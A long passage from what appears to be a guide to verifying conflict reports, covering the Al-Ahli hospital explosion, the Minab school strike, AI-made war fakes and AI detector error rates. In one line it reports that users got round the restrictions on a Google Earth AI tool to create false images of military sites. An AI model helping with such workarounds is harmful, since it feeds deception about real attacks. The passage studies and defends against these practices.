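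The reviewer can then separate supporting reports with original information from those that copied other reports. If a source is wrong one time in five, three independent sources will all be wrong less than 1% of the time, but three copies of one source will all be wrong one time in five. An outlet's politics are a poor guide to whether its reporting is independent. *Overcoming OSINT overload during chaotic events like the Israel-Hamas conflict*, a blog post by Factal, which sells verified news alerts, describes false reports in October 2023 of Hamas paragliders entering northern Israel. Israeli, Palestinian, Lebanese, Iranian and Iraqi outlets shared them for about an hour, until the Israeli military denied them. A reviewer could easily have taken agreement between Israeli and Iranian media as strong confirmation.

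### Establishing place and time

Bellingcat's *Separating Fact from Fiction on Social Media in Times of Conflict* (2023) warns that people attach real footage to false claims, so the reviewer still needs to establish where and when a genuine video was filmed. To find the place (geolocation), the reviewer compares lasting features such as rooflines, road junctions and minarets with satellite or street-level images. Geolocation can test an official account. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the *Washington Post* used it to study the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. Its team worked out where a Palestinian fighter in one video had stood in relation to her, which helped dispel an Israeli claim about him.

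Shadows give the time of day. If a three-metre lamp post casts a shadow 5.2 metres long, the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is 3 ÷ 5.2. The sun reaches this height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which it was. Shadows don't establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in early March as in early October. Weather records can rule out some days, and satellite images from before and after an attack can narrow the range further.

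For a night attack like the one in Talmira, sound may help more. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the gap between the flash and the bang in a video gives the explosion's distance from the camera. A phone in Talmira would record the bang from a depot in Veshti, six kilometres away, about 18 seconds after the flash. If the gap is two seconds, the explosion was in or near Talmira.

A video's upload time shows only that it was recorded no later than that. After an internet shutdown, footage from several days may appear online within an hour. Bellingcat's *A Guide To Monitoring Conflict Amidst a Sea of Misinformation* (2025) uses India, which had 84 internet shutdowns in 2024, as its main example.

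### Preserving the material

The best-known written standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley first released in 2020. It divides verification into three checks: who the source is, whether the file and its metadata show signs of alteration, and whether the content matches what investigators can establish about the place and time.

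The Protocol also tells investigators to preserve material before analysing it, because posts disappear. They should save the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, any embedded files, and a note of who captured it and when. They should also calculate a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since capture, but not that the video was genuine when it was captured.

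The Protocol is intended for investigators whose findings may end up in court, so a monitoring team with 1,300 flags cannot follow all of it for every flag. It also sets principles without specifying thresholds, such as how many matching landmarks establish a location, so two careful teams can follow it and reach different conclusions.

### Rating sources and claims separately

A reviewer has to ask what each source could have known and what it stood to gain, because the best-informed source often has the most at stake. The resident of Talmira could see bodies but probably could not tell whose jet had flown over in the dark. The ministry knows what its aircraft did that night but also has the strongest reason to lie about it.

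Admissions against a source's interest deserve extra weight, but only if the speaker was in a position to know. After the Gaza hospital explosion, an aide to Israel's prime minister posted that the Israeli air force had struck a Hamas base inside a hospital, then deleted the post. The aide could have based the post on early news reports alone.

NATO's rating scale, also known as the Admiralty code, gives each report separate ratings for the source (a letter) and the information (a number).

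| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Cannot be judged | 6: Cannot be judged |

A new Telegram account would get an F, which means that its record is unknown, not that it is worse than an E. A claim from an unreliable ministry would be rated E1 if other evidence confirmed it. But the top credibility grade requires confirmation by other sources, so an analyst who has not checked for copying could mistake copied reports for confirmation and give the clinic story in Talmira a 1.

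In practice, analysts find it hard to judge the two ratings independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from a US Army field exercise in 1968 and found that most had matching ratings, such as B2 or C3. If the number nearly always matches the letter, it adds little information. For *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Michael Samet asked army officers to turn the ratings into probabilities. The officers disagreed considerably about what the same rating meant and paid more attention to the number than to the letter.

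More recent experiments had similar results. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) showed two groups of professional analysts, 25 and 27 people, every combination of letter and number and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the two ratings were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers for the same combination. Analysts therefore interpret ratings such as A5 and E1 least consistently, although these ratings are the main reason for having two scales. The experiments tested how people read ratings, so they don't show how often two analysts would give the same report the same rating. A written reason beside each rating would probably help the next reader more than the code alone.

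### Comparing rival explanations

When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, some analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every important piece of evidence, then marks in a grid whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tries to disprove each explanation, provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it, and checks whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong.

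Heuer's idea about useful evidence has a simple mathematical form. For two explanations, A and B,

odds of A over B, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if A is true) ÷ P(evidence if B is true).

The bakery in Talmira would be about equally likely to be in ruins whether a government jet or a foreign one dropped the bomb, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. A fragment from a type of bomb that only the foreign air force owns would change them greatly.

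ACH is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Controlled tests give it little support.

- Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, used the disputed explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* as their test case. ACH reduced the bias only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.
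- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent.
- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final probabilities than analysts who used no set method.

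Many analysts in the 2018 study gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Correcting these mathematically and then averaging them across analysts worked much better than ACH, reducing the average error by 61%. A team could do the same with a disputed strike by asking several reviewers for separate probabilities before they discuss it. All of these experiments used artificial or historical problems with tidy evidence, so ACH may do better or worse in a real investigation. The grid is still a useful record of what the reviewer considered, but it does not prove that the answer is right.

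The reviewer may conclude that both claims can be true, that one no longer has any support, or that neither has been disproved. A reviewer who leaves the question open should write down what evidence would settle it, so that the team recognises it if it arrives.

### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

At about 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war in Gaza, a munition exploded in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many families had taken shelter. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike, while the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas.

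Several large news organisations gave prominence to the ministry's version before anyone could check it. The *New York Times* led its home page with headlines about an Israeli strike and at least 500 dead, and began to tone them down only after about two hours. According to Nieman Lab (2023), the paper later conceded that its editors should have been more explicit about what they could verify. The BBC apologised for a correspondent who had speculated on air that it was hard to see what the explosion could be other than an Israeli strike. Michigan Public (2023) also faults Reuters and the Associated Press, and notes that the early coverage was said to have helped inspire protests across the Middle East. The ministry was well placed to know that many people had died, but it had no obvious way of knowing so soon who had fired the munition.

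The death toll has never been settled either. Airwars records that the ministry first gave 500 dead and revised it to 471 the next day. Other accounts trace the 500 to a mistranslated figure for dead and injured combined, which would be the same mistake as in Talmira. The director of al-Shifa Hospital, which received the victims, put the toll closer to 250, and US intelligence estimated 100 to 300. Human Rights Watch (2023) could not corroborate the figure of 471. It considered the number out of proportion to the visible damage and the ratio of 471 dead to 342 injured unusually high.

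Airwars calculated its own minimum of 63 from names and family references in social media posts. Since 63 is a lower limit, it doesn't contradict any of the higher figures. The Airwars entry does contain a contradiction that very simple software could catch, because it gives one survivor's age as 43 and her mother's as 17.

### One video and several wrong conclusions

Much of the argument about responsibility depended on a few seconds of live Al Jazeera footage, which showed a light climbing over Gaza and exploding in mid-air, followed by an explosion at the hospital. An Israeli military spokesman held up a still from it on CNN and the BBC as a picture of the failed rocket. On 21 October the Associated Press published *Rocket from Gaza appeared to go astray, likely caused deadly hospital explosion*, an analysis that relied heavily on the same footage. Half a dozen experts told AP that the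 most likely explanation was a rocket that had broken up and fallen on the hospital. CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* reached similar conclusions the same day.

Hours after AP published, an analyst on X pointed to footage from a camera in Bat Yam, an Israeli town 38 miles from the hospital. Footage from one camera can't show whether an object is near or distant, but an investigator with a second camera angle can locate the object by drawing a line from each camera and finding where the lines cross. The second angle showed that the missile had come from Israel and exploded far from the hospital.

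*Israeli Disinformation*, by the London-based research group Forensic Architecture, gives the full calculation. The group placed both videos in a 3D model and put the mid-air explosion at an altitude of 5 kilometres, 5.7 kilometres from the hospital and outside Gaza. Debris falling from that height would take about 31 seconds to reach the ground, but the hospital explosion came 8 seconds after the mid-air one. To reach the hospital in that time, a fragment would have had to average about 950 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound. The missile turned twice in mid-air, which suggested that it was a guided Israeli interceptor.

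The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch also concluded that the footage was unrelated to the hospital. RUSI researcher Justin Bronk disagreed. RUSI's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023) quotes him as seeing a rocket motor change course violently and then break up. BBC Verify's *Synced videos show moment of Al-Ahli hospital blast* was more cautious, lining up three clips and finding too little visual evidence to connect the two explosions.

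The outlets and experts who got it wrong had all interpreted the same few seconds of video, so they corroborated one another less than they seemed to. Al Jazeera's *Hijacking truth* blames groupthink among open-source analysts. Al Jazeera is hardly neutral about a dispute over its own footage, and it initially misidentified the missile as Palestinian, but its complaint fits what happened. When six experts share a mistaken assumption about distance, their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be.

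### What the corrections changed

AP and CNN both withdrew the video as evidence in November but kept their conclusions. Xiong, Melwani and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast* that CNN still thought a malfunctioning rocket was the likely cause. AP cited other videos of at least 17 rockets leaving Gaza in the direction of the hospital, the small crater, the sound of an incoming projectile, and Telegram posts in which armed groups announced rocket fire at about that time.

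Keeping the conclusion was reasonable, but losing the main evidence should have lowered the stated confidence. Suppose the odds in favour of a Palestinian rocket were 12 to 1 with the video, and the video had quadrupled them. Without it, the odds are 3 to 1, and the probability falls from 92% to 75%. "Most likely" describes both probabilities, so readers cannot see the drop from that wording.

AP's updated case also included a video from the Israeli border community of Netiv Ha'asara that shows rocket launches followed by a large explosion. *Le Monde* had already reported on 25 October that this was a different explosion, in another place and more than 20 seconds earlier. If *Le Monde* is right, AP's correction left a second error in place.

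### The physical evidence

Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) used an Instagram video to locate what appeared to be the crater the day after the blast. Human Rights Watch later estimated from photographs that it was about 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 centimetres deep. That is far too small for the large bombs Israel had been dropping on Gaza, and Human Rights Watch called such a bomb "highly unlikely". A video filmed 160 metres from the hospital recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, which is evidence against both bombs and artillery shells.

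Human Rights Watch attributed the burned cars and the fireball to rocket propellant that had ignited other fuel on the site. Forensic Architecture disputes this. It tracked all 17 visible rockets in the salvo that Israel blamed and found that their motors stopped burning about 4 kilometres west of the hospital, at similar speeds. An unnamed aerospace expert told the group that rockets rarely stop burning with fuel left inside. If that is correct, none of the 17 could have brought much fuel to the car park. But a burned-out rocket could still have carried its warhead into a row of cars with full tanks, and the analysis does not cover a rocket that the cameras missed. The finding so far weakens the propellant explanation but does not rule out a rocket.

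The grid below applies Heuer's method to the main evidence, in simplified form.

| Evidence | Large Israeli bomb | Israeli artillery shell | Small Israeli missile | Palestinian rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater under a metre long | Against | Mostly against | Fits | Fits |
| Sound of a motor | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Fireball and burned cars | Against | Against | Fits if it ignited other fuel | Fits |
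| No marks from pre-formed fragments | Little bearing | Little bearing | Against some common types | Fits |
| All 17 tracked rockets burned out | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing | Against leftover propellant |
| Mid-air explosion on Al Jazeera | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |

A large bomb and an artillery shell both fit the evidence poorly. The evidence favours a Palestinian rocket over a small Israeli missile, but that comparison depends on the fire and the fragment marks, which are harder to interpret than the size of a hole. Investigators also disagreed about the direction of impact. In its first analysis, Forensic Architecture had the munition arriving from the north-east, the direction of Israel, while CNN thought the scorch marks fitted a rocket from the south-west. CNN also noted that a rocket that breaks up in flight may not land in the direction it was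 travelling.

The medical evidence is just as hard to interpret. A nurse at al-Shifa told Human Rights Watch that most of the wounded had second- or third-degree burns, which suggests a fuel fire. Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon who was at Al-Ahli that evening, later told Forensic Architecture that most of the injuries he saw came from fragments. Both could be right if they treated different patients, and medical records might show whether they did.

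Fragments of the munition would probably settle its type, but nobody has published any. Human Rights Watch found signs that the authorities in Gaza had collected them. A photograph shows a police explosives team at the crater, and a witness said Interior Ministry staff took all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show the remains to the world, but another said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". US intelligence officials argued that Palestinian armed groups would almost certainly have publicised Israeli fragments if they had found any. This inference about motive is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a fragment would be.

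Israel's evidence had problems too. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) describes an official Israeli post with a video filmed about an hour after the explosion, which Israel later removed. Israel also released a recording that it presented as a phone call about a failed rocket. Al-Bab (2023) quotes the audio investigators Earshot, who found that somebody had edited two separate recordings together. Earshot could not say whether the conversation was fake, but rejected the recording as evidence. A reviewer should give the recording no weight, but poor evidence from one side doesn't make the other side's account true.

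Three years later, responsibility remains formally unresolved. Airwars classes the incident as contested and lists between 63 and 471 deaths. It last updated the entry in October 2025, to add an Israeli military post that did not change its assessment. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes*, published in September 2026, treats the episode as damaging to the credibility of visual investigation, because readers had come to expect certainty from it. The published evidence makes a large Israeli bomb very unlikely and a Palestinian rocket the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't identify who launched the munition.

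### How practitioners use AI

The Al-Ahli investigators worked mostly by hand. Stampe and Grimme (2026) studied how analysts now combine manual work with software. For *Piloting the Integration of AI‐Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation*, they interviewed 14 experts from armed forces, police, government agencies, companies and research, 12 of them in Germany. Each interview lasted about an hour and included a trial of a dashboard with more than 110,000 posts about climate change.

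The experts used AI mainly to sort and filter material, transcribe audio and extract text from images. Analysts always checked the output of automated screening themselves. They usually wanted to know who had posted something first and how it had spread, but anonymous accounts on Telegram made that difficult. AI summaries were useful for a quick overview but much less useful when a decision had to be traceable to its evidence. The experts cared more about links to the original data than about explanations of how a model worked.

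A Swiss armed forces expert said that when analysts build on a mistaken finding, the "error cascades right through to the end". Combining more datasets can make this worse by making it harder to see where a claim came from. Some public bodies avoided AI tools altogether because they could not establish where the data would go. The study had a small sample and excluded fact-checkers, whose work is closest to a reviewer's. It also recorded what experts said they did, so it cannot show how many errors their checks caught.

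Wider research has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collection and analysis but little on verification. The field had no standard benchmark for comparing systems, and researchers had tested AI agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to mislead them.

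### Finding places and sources with AI

Geolocation accuracy is easier to measure because each photograph has a correct location. In *PIGEON* (2023), Haas, Skreta and colleagues presented a model that was trained on street-level images and placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location, worldwide. This would greatly narrow a search, but a model with that margin of error could not distinguish Talmira from Veshti.

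General-purpose models have since become useful for geolocation. In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), Bellingcat gave 20 models the same 25 unpublished travel photographs. Three OpenAI models did slightly better than Google Lens, the image search tool that many investigators already used. Every model sometimes gave a completely wrong answer. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to current accuracy. The photographs were also easier in one respect than those from a war, where the shop signs and rooflines that a model relies on may have been destroyed.

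AI tools did worse at tracing sources in tests from that period. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Sometimes they cited a republished copy instead of the original, a serious fault when counting independent sources. Newer tools probably make this mistake less often, but the test covered only published articles, whereas the first report of a strike may be a deleted post or a voice message.

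The safest use of a model is to suggest a location or original source that the reviewer can check. For a photograph from Talmira, the model should list the features it recognised so the reviewer can look for them on a satellite image. The reviewer should also find out whether the model searched the web. If it found the rebel channel's caption and repeated the location, its answer adds no independent support, however confident it sounds.

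## Fabricated footage, false corroboration and false accusations of fakery

The Al Jazeera footage of the Al-Ahli explosion was genuine, but investigators misread it. Governments and armed groups also produce footage to mislead. To hide its strike on the bakery in Talmira, the ministry could release an AI-made video of a burning depot in Veshti. Software would flag the video as contradicting the true reports, and a reviewer would have to disprove it. Twenty friendly accounts could repost the clip with small changes, so that it appeared to come from twenty separate witnesses. The ministry could also release so many clips that the reviewers ran out of time, or claim that the human rights group's photographs were AI-generated.

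All of this now takes little effort. According to iAfrica, the digital media expert Timothy Graham told the BBC that convincing war footage once required professional video production but can now be made in minutes.

### Videos of captures that never happened

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, maps the front line in Ukraine partly from videos that analysts can match to a place. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have exploited this by sneaking into places their army does not hold and raising a flag on camera. ISW responded by adding a separate map layer for infiltrations, to distinguish brief visits from control. In 2026, the soldiers no longer needed to enter these places, because the footage could be fabricated.

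ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports at least 35 flag-raising videos between 1 June and 30 August that analysts suspected had been altered with AI. Commercial detection software had high confidence that at least 10 of them were altered. The typical fake adds a soldier and a flag to real footage of a village. Geolocation then identifies the village correctly, which makes the clip seem credible. Some Russian military bloggers supplied maps to help analysts confirm the location.

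The analysts therefore examined the soldiers and flags instead of the landscape. They found soldiers of impossible size, mismatched shadows and a flag that melted into a roof. Quick zooms, pans and cuts often kept the inserted figures on screen only briefly. The volunteer mapping project GeoConfirmed verified the location of a video from Bilyi Kolodiaz, posted on 27 July, but noticed that the soldier and then the flag vanished for no visible reason. The Insider reports that the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState still showed the settlement fully under Ukrainian control.

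Comparing footage with the real landscape can still expose cruder fakes. Webtekno's *Rusya'nın 'Sahte Savaş Görüntüleri' Ürettiği Tespit Edildi* reports that DeepState examined a video from the edge of Oskil and found that the software had added nonexistent buildings and turned hangars into detached houses.

ISW does not name the detection software or give its error rate. For as many as 25 of the 35 videos, ISW's suspicion seems to rest on visual oddities and on how far the village lay from the front line. But the front line comes from ISW's own map, so these videos are not independent evidence that the map is right. The Bilyi Kolodiaz case is stronger because Russian sources also called the video altered, and one claimed that a Russian general had dismissed the regiment's commander over it.

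A fake video, like the edited recording Israel released after the Al-Ahli explosion, does not settle whether the claim it supports is true. ISW found that most, but not all, of the settlements claimed in fake videos were under Ukrainian control on 31 August.

The way the videos spread also made them look corroborated. At a staged meeting on 3 July, President Putin greatly exaggerated Russia's advances in Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four suspect videos of soldiers waving flags there. On 4 July, an aide said Putin had stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump. The defence ministry, the state news agency TASS, army units and bloggers have all carried or promoted suspect footage during the campaign. Software that counted them as separate sources would treat a capture as well supported even if the claim rested on one edited clip.

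ISW's statements differ on when the practice began. Its September report dates the first AI-altered flag video it saw to 11 June, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia turns to AI-made victory videos as battlefield gains in Ukraine stall* quotes an ISW assessment from 11 May that already described a growing number of AI-generated flag-raisings. ISW may have meant wholly generated footage in May and altered footage in June, but it does not explain the difference.

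The fakes have since expanded from flag-raisings, which distort maps, to strikes, which can add invented attacks to a database. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip posted on 15 November that supposedly shows a Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka. ISW cites the clip as doctored.

### Fakes and missing satellite images in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first two weeks, the *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The fakes showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened, protesting soldiers who did not exist, and the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed an attack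 on the ship, but the US said the attack had failed and left it undamaged. Real combat footage is usually distant and shot at night, the newspaper noted, while the fakes resembled action films, but forgers can easily make their fakes look more like real footage.

The count covers only fakes that one newspaper found, but even 110 would overwhelm a small team. At two hours each, checking them would take 220 hours, nearly the full working time of three reviewers for those two weeks. Making them would take far less time. A team can save some of this work by keeping a file of the fakes it has identified and matching new posts against it, since many posts carry the same clip. This helps less against campaigns that produce many different videos. Kyiv Post reports that the company Sensity AI found more than 1,000 synthetic videos in a single Russian campaign, with separate messages for soldiers,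 civilians and Western audiences.

Old footage with a false caption also takes up reviewers' time. The news aggregator Particle.news' *AI War Footage Surge and Battlefield Targeting Tech* reports that fact-checkers counted at least 12 miscaptioned videos and seven AI-made or enhanced images about the Iran conflict in one week. An AI detector could classify all 19 correctly and still pass the 12 miscaptioned videos as genuine.

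Fakes also reached newsrooms through suppliers that editors trusted. The Decoder reports that *Der Spiegel* removed several images from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-made. The images came from the agency SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other affected outlets included *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the broadcaster WDR and *Stern*. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling their source. A monitor that saw similar pictures in five respected outlets might have counted five separate editorial checks, although all five outlets had relied on the same supply chain.

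Satellite images could have exposed some of the false claims, but they became harder to get. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies told the *Washington Post* that they were not acting on government orders. Planet Labs later said that, after a request from the US government, it would withhold images of the conflict zone indefinitely, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Wired* report.

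In Talmira, a two-week delay would leave the ministry's story about a burning depot in Veshti unchecked while most readers were still interested. Fakes can circulate during that delay. The *Tehran Times* published an AI-manipulated Google Earth picture as a satellite image of a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar. ISW expects Russian sources to try the same, and notes that users had bypassed the restrictions on a Google Earth AI tool to create false images of military sites.

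### How often AI detectors are wrong

Detection software is an obvious defence against large numbers of fakes because it runs in seconds. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war and made two versions of each with AI tools. One version had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had a change that altered the image's meaning, such as smoke over an intact nuclear facility. A score of 50% or more counted as a verdict that the image was AI-made.

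| Detector | Authentic images called AI-made | Lightly edited images called AI-made | Heavily altered images called AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because NewsGuard's article contradicts itself, giving nine images and also a rate of 73.33%, which would be 11.

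The two detectors that never flagged an authentic image missed more altered images than the others did. AI or Not has the best overall figures, but it labeled 87% of the lightly edited images as AI-made. News photographers routinely adjust light and contrast, so its error rate on published photographs could be well above one in 15. All these rates are rough because each group had only 15 images. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic images would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 15.

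As with contradiction flags, the reliability of a verdict depends on the base rate. If one image in ten were heavily altered and the rest authentic, a verdict of "AI-made" would be right only about 18% of the time from ScamAI and 34% from ZeroGPT at these error rates.

Running several detectors does not solve the problem. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. A team that required all five to agree would have caught at most five of the 15 heavily altered images, and a team that acted on any single verdict would have wrongly called at least six authentic images fake. NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool, and Sightengine says it sells more advanced models that catch lighter edits. Newer versions may do better, but they will also have to detect newer fakes.

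High scores can be wrong too. In March, false rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself in a café, which the detector Hive rated 96.9% likely to be AI-made. Users shared the score as proof that he was dead. But Reuters had matched the background to stock footage of the café, and the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background misled Hive. Hive correctly gave a score of 99% to an AI-made video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. A reviewer who saw only the two scores would have had almost no basis for believing one video and rejecting the other.

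Chatbots are worse suited to the task, although many people use them for it. Replies to users from Grok, the chatbot built into X, described the fake Tel Aviv video as real. Rubinson calls Grok one of the biggest spreaders of false claims on the platform, as iAfrica reports, and notes that X does not claim it can reliably detect AI-made material. A chatbot's answer is a reason to look for evidence, such as an earlier copy of the clip. AFP's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025), for instance, describes how its fact-checkers used a reverse image search in June 2025 to trace fake videos of damage in Tel Aviv to their original source, a TikTok account that produces AI content. Anyone can check that source, which makes it much better evidence than a percentage.

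### Genuine photographs called fake

Anyone who wants to discredit a true report can cite a detector's mistaken result, or even invent a result without using a real detector. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X who claimed to be a visual effects artist called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated", and posted coloured heatmaps along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT. Two specialists examined the heatmaps for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). Nikos Sarris explained that detectors of AI-generated images typically judge the whole picture, whereas these heatmaps marked supposed faults in particular places. İlke Demir thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated, partly because their legend read "Low / High / Map".

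Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side, which showed the same people in the same positions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, photographed the scene seconds later from another angle. The Parspix/Abaca wire service distributed both men's work, so they were not fully independent sources. Still, consistent pictures from two angles are hard to fake. Abaca also distributed the SalamPix images that *Der Spiegel* withdrew, so an agency's name alone is not enough to establish whether a picture is genuine.

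In another case, the accuser used a real forensic method on the wrong file. On 9 March, the *New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new Supreme Leader. A group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a thread with an error level analysis as evidence that the photograph was fabricated. The method resaves an image at a known compression level and shows how much each part changes, which can reveal a pasted area because it may change differently from its surroundings. The group had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result mainly reflected the screenshot's compression. The thread drew more than 600,000 views, and anlen and Alimardani judge that the false claim reached far more people than any correction.

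A reviewer can often quickly test an accusation that coloured patterns from an image-analysis tool show an image is fake. The accuser should be able to name the tool and supply the exact file. If the same procedure produces the same patterns on an undisputed photograph, the patterns are not evidence of fakery.

In 2018, researchers predicted that convincing fakes would help people dismiss real evidence, and called this the "liar's dividend". Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe a cynical example. In April 2024, somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photograph taken at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-made. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the doctored copy kept spreading.

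Fakes can also damage a true claim they appear to support. Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. In April, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-made picture of blood-soaked streets as evidence of those killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, which gave the Iranian government an example to cite when dismissing genuine evidence. A monitor that recorded the exposure as evidence against the reports of killings would make the error the government wanted.

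Suspicion of a source can mislead people in the same way. In May 2025, a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site of the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Many viewers said it was AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot describe the footage as real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, as propaganda. A reviewer needs to record those two judgements separately.

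### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. The accusation was easy to believe because the Iranian government has a long record of lying about deaths, which was a reason to check the photograph but not to reject it.

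President Trump denied American responsibility for the strike on an Iranian school by blaming Iran. According to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, he said that Iranian munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever", then acknowledged days later that he did not know enough about the strike. The evidence pointed to the United States. In NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, several analysts said that no Iranian missile resembled the one in a video of the attack. One of them, N.R. Jenzen-Jones, noted that only the United States was using Tomahawk cruise missiles in this war. Weapons analysts also identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk.

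Within a week, the first two stages of the US military's own damage assessment also indicated that the United States had hit the school. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports this for CNN, citing three unnamed sources. American responsibility is therefore well supported by several kinds of evidence. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

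The death toll is less certain. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, while Alimardani and Rigot cite Iranian authorities for about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The minimums are compatible with the higher figures, but totals of 170 and 182 can't both be final. One count may be older, or somebody may have misreported a total of 168 dead as 168 dead children, although no published account establishes this.

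### The information behind the Minab strike

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials said in October that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the *New York Times*, CNN and Bloomberg. Some of them may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

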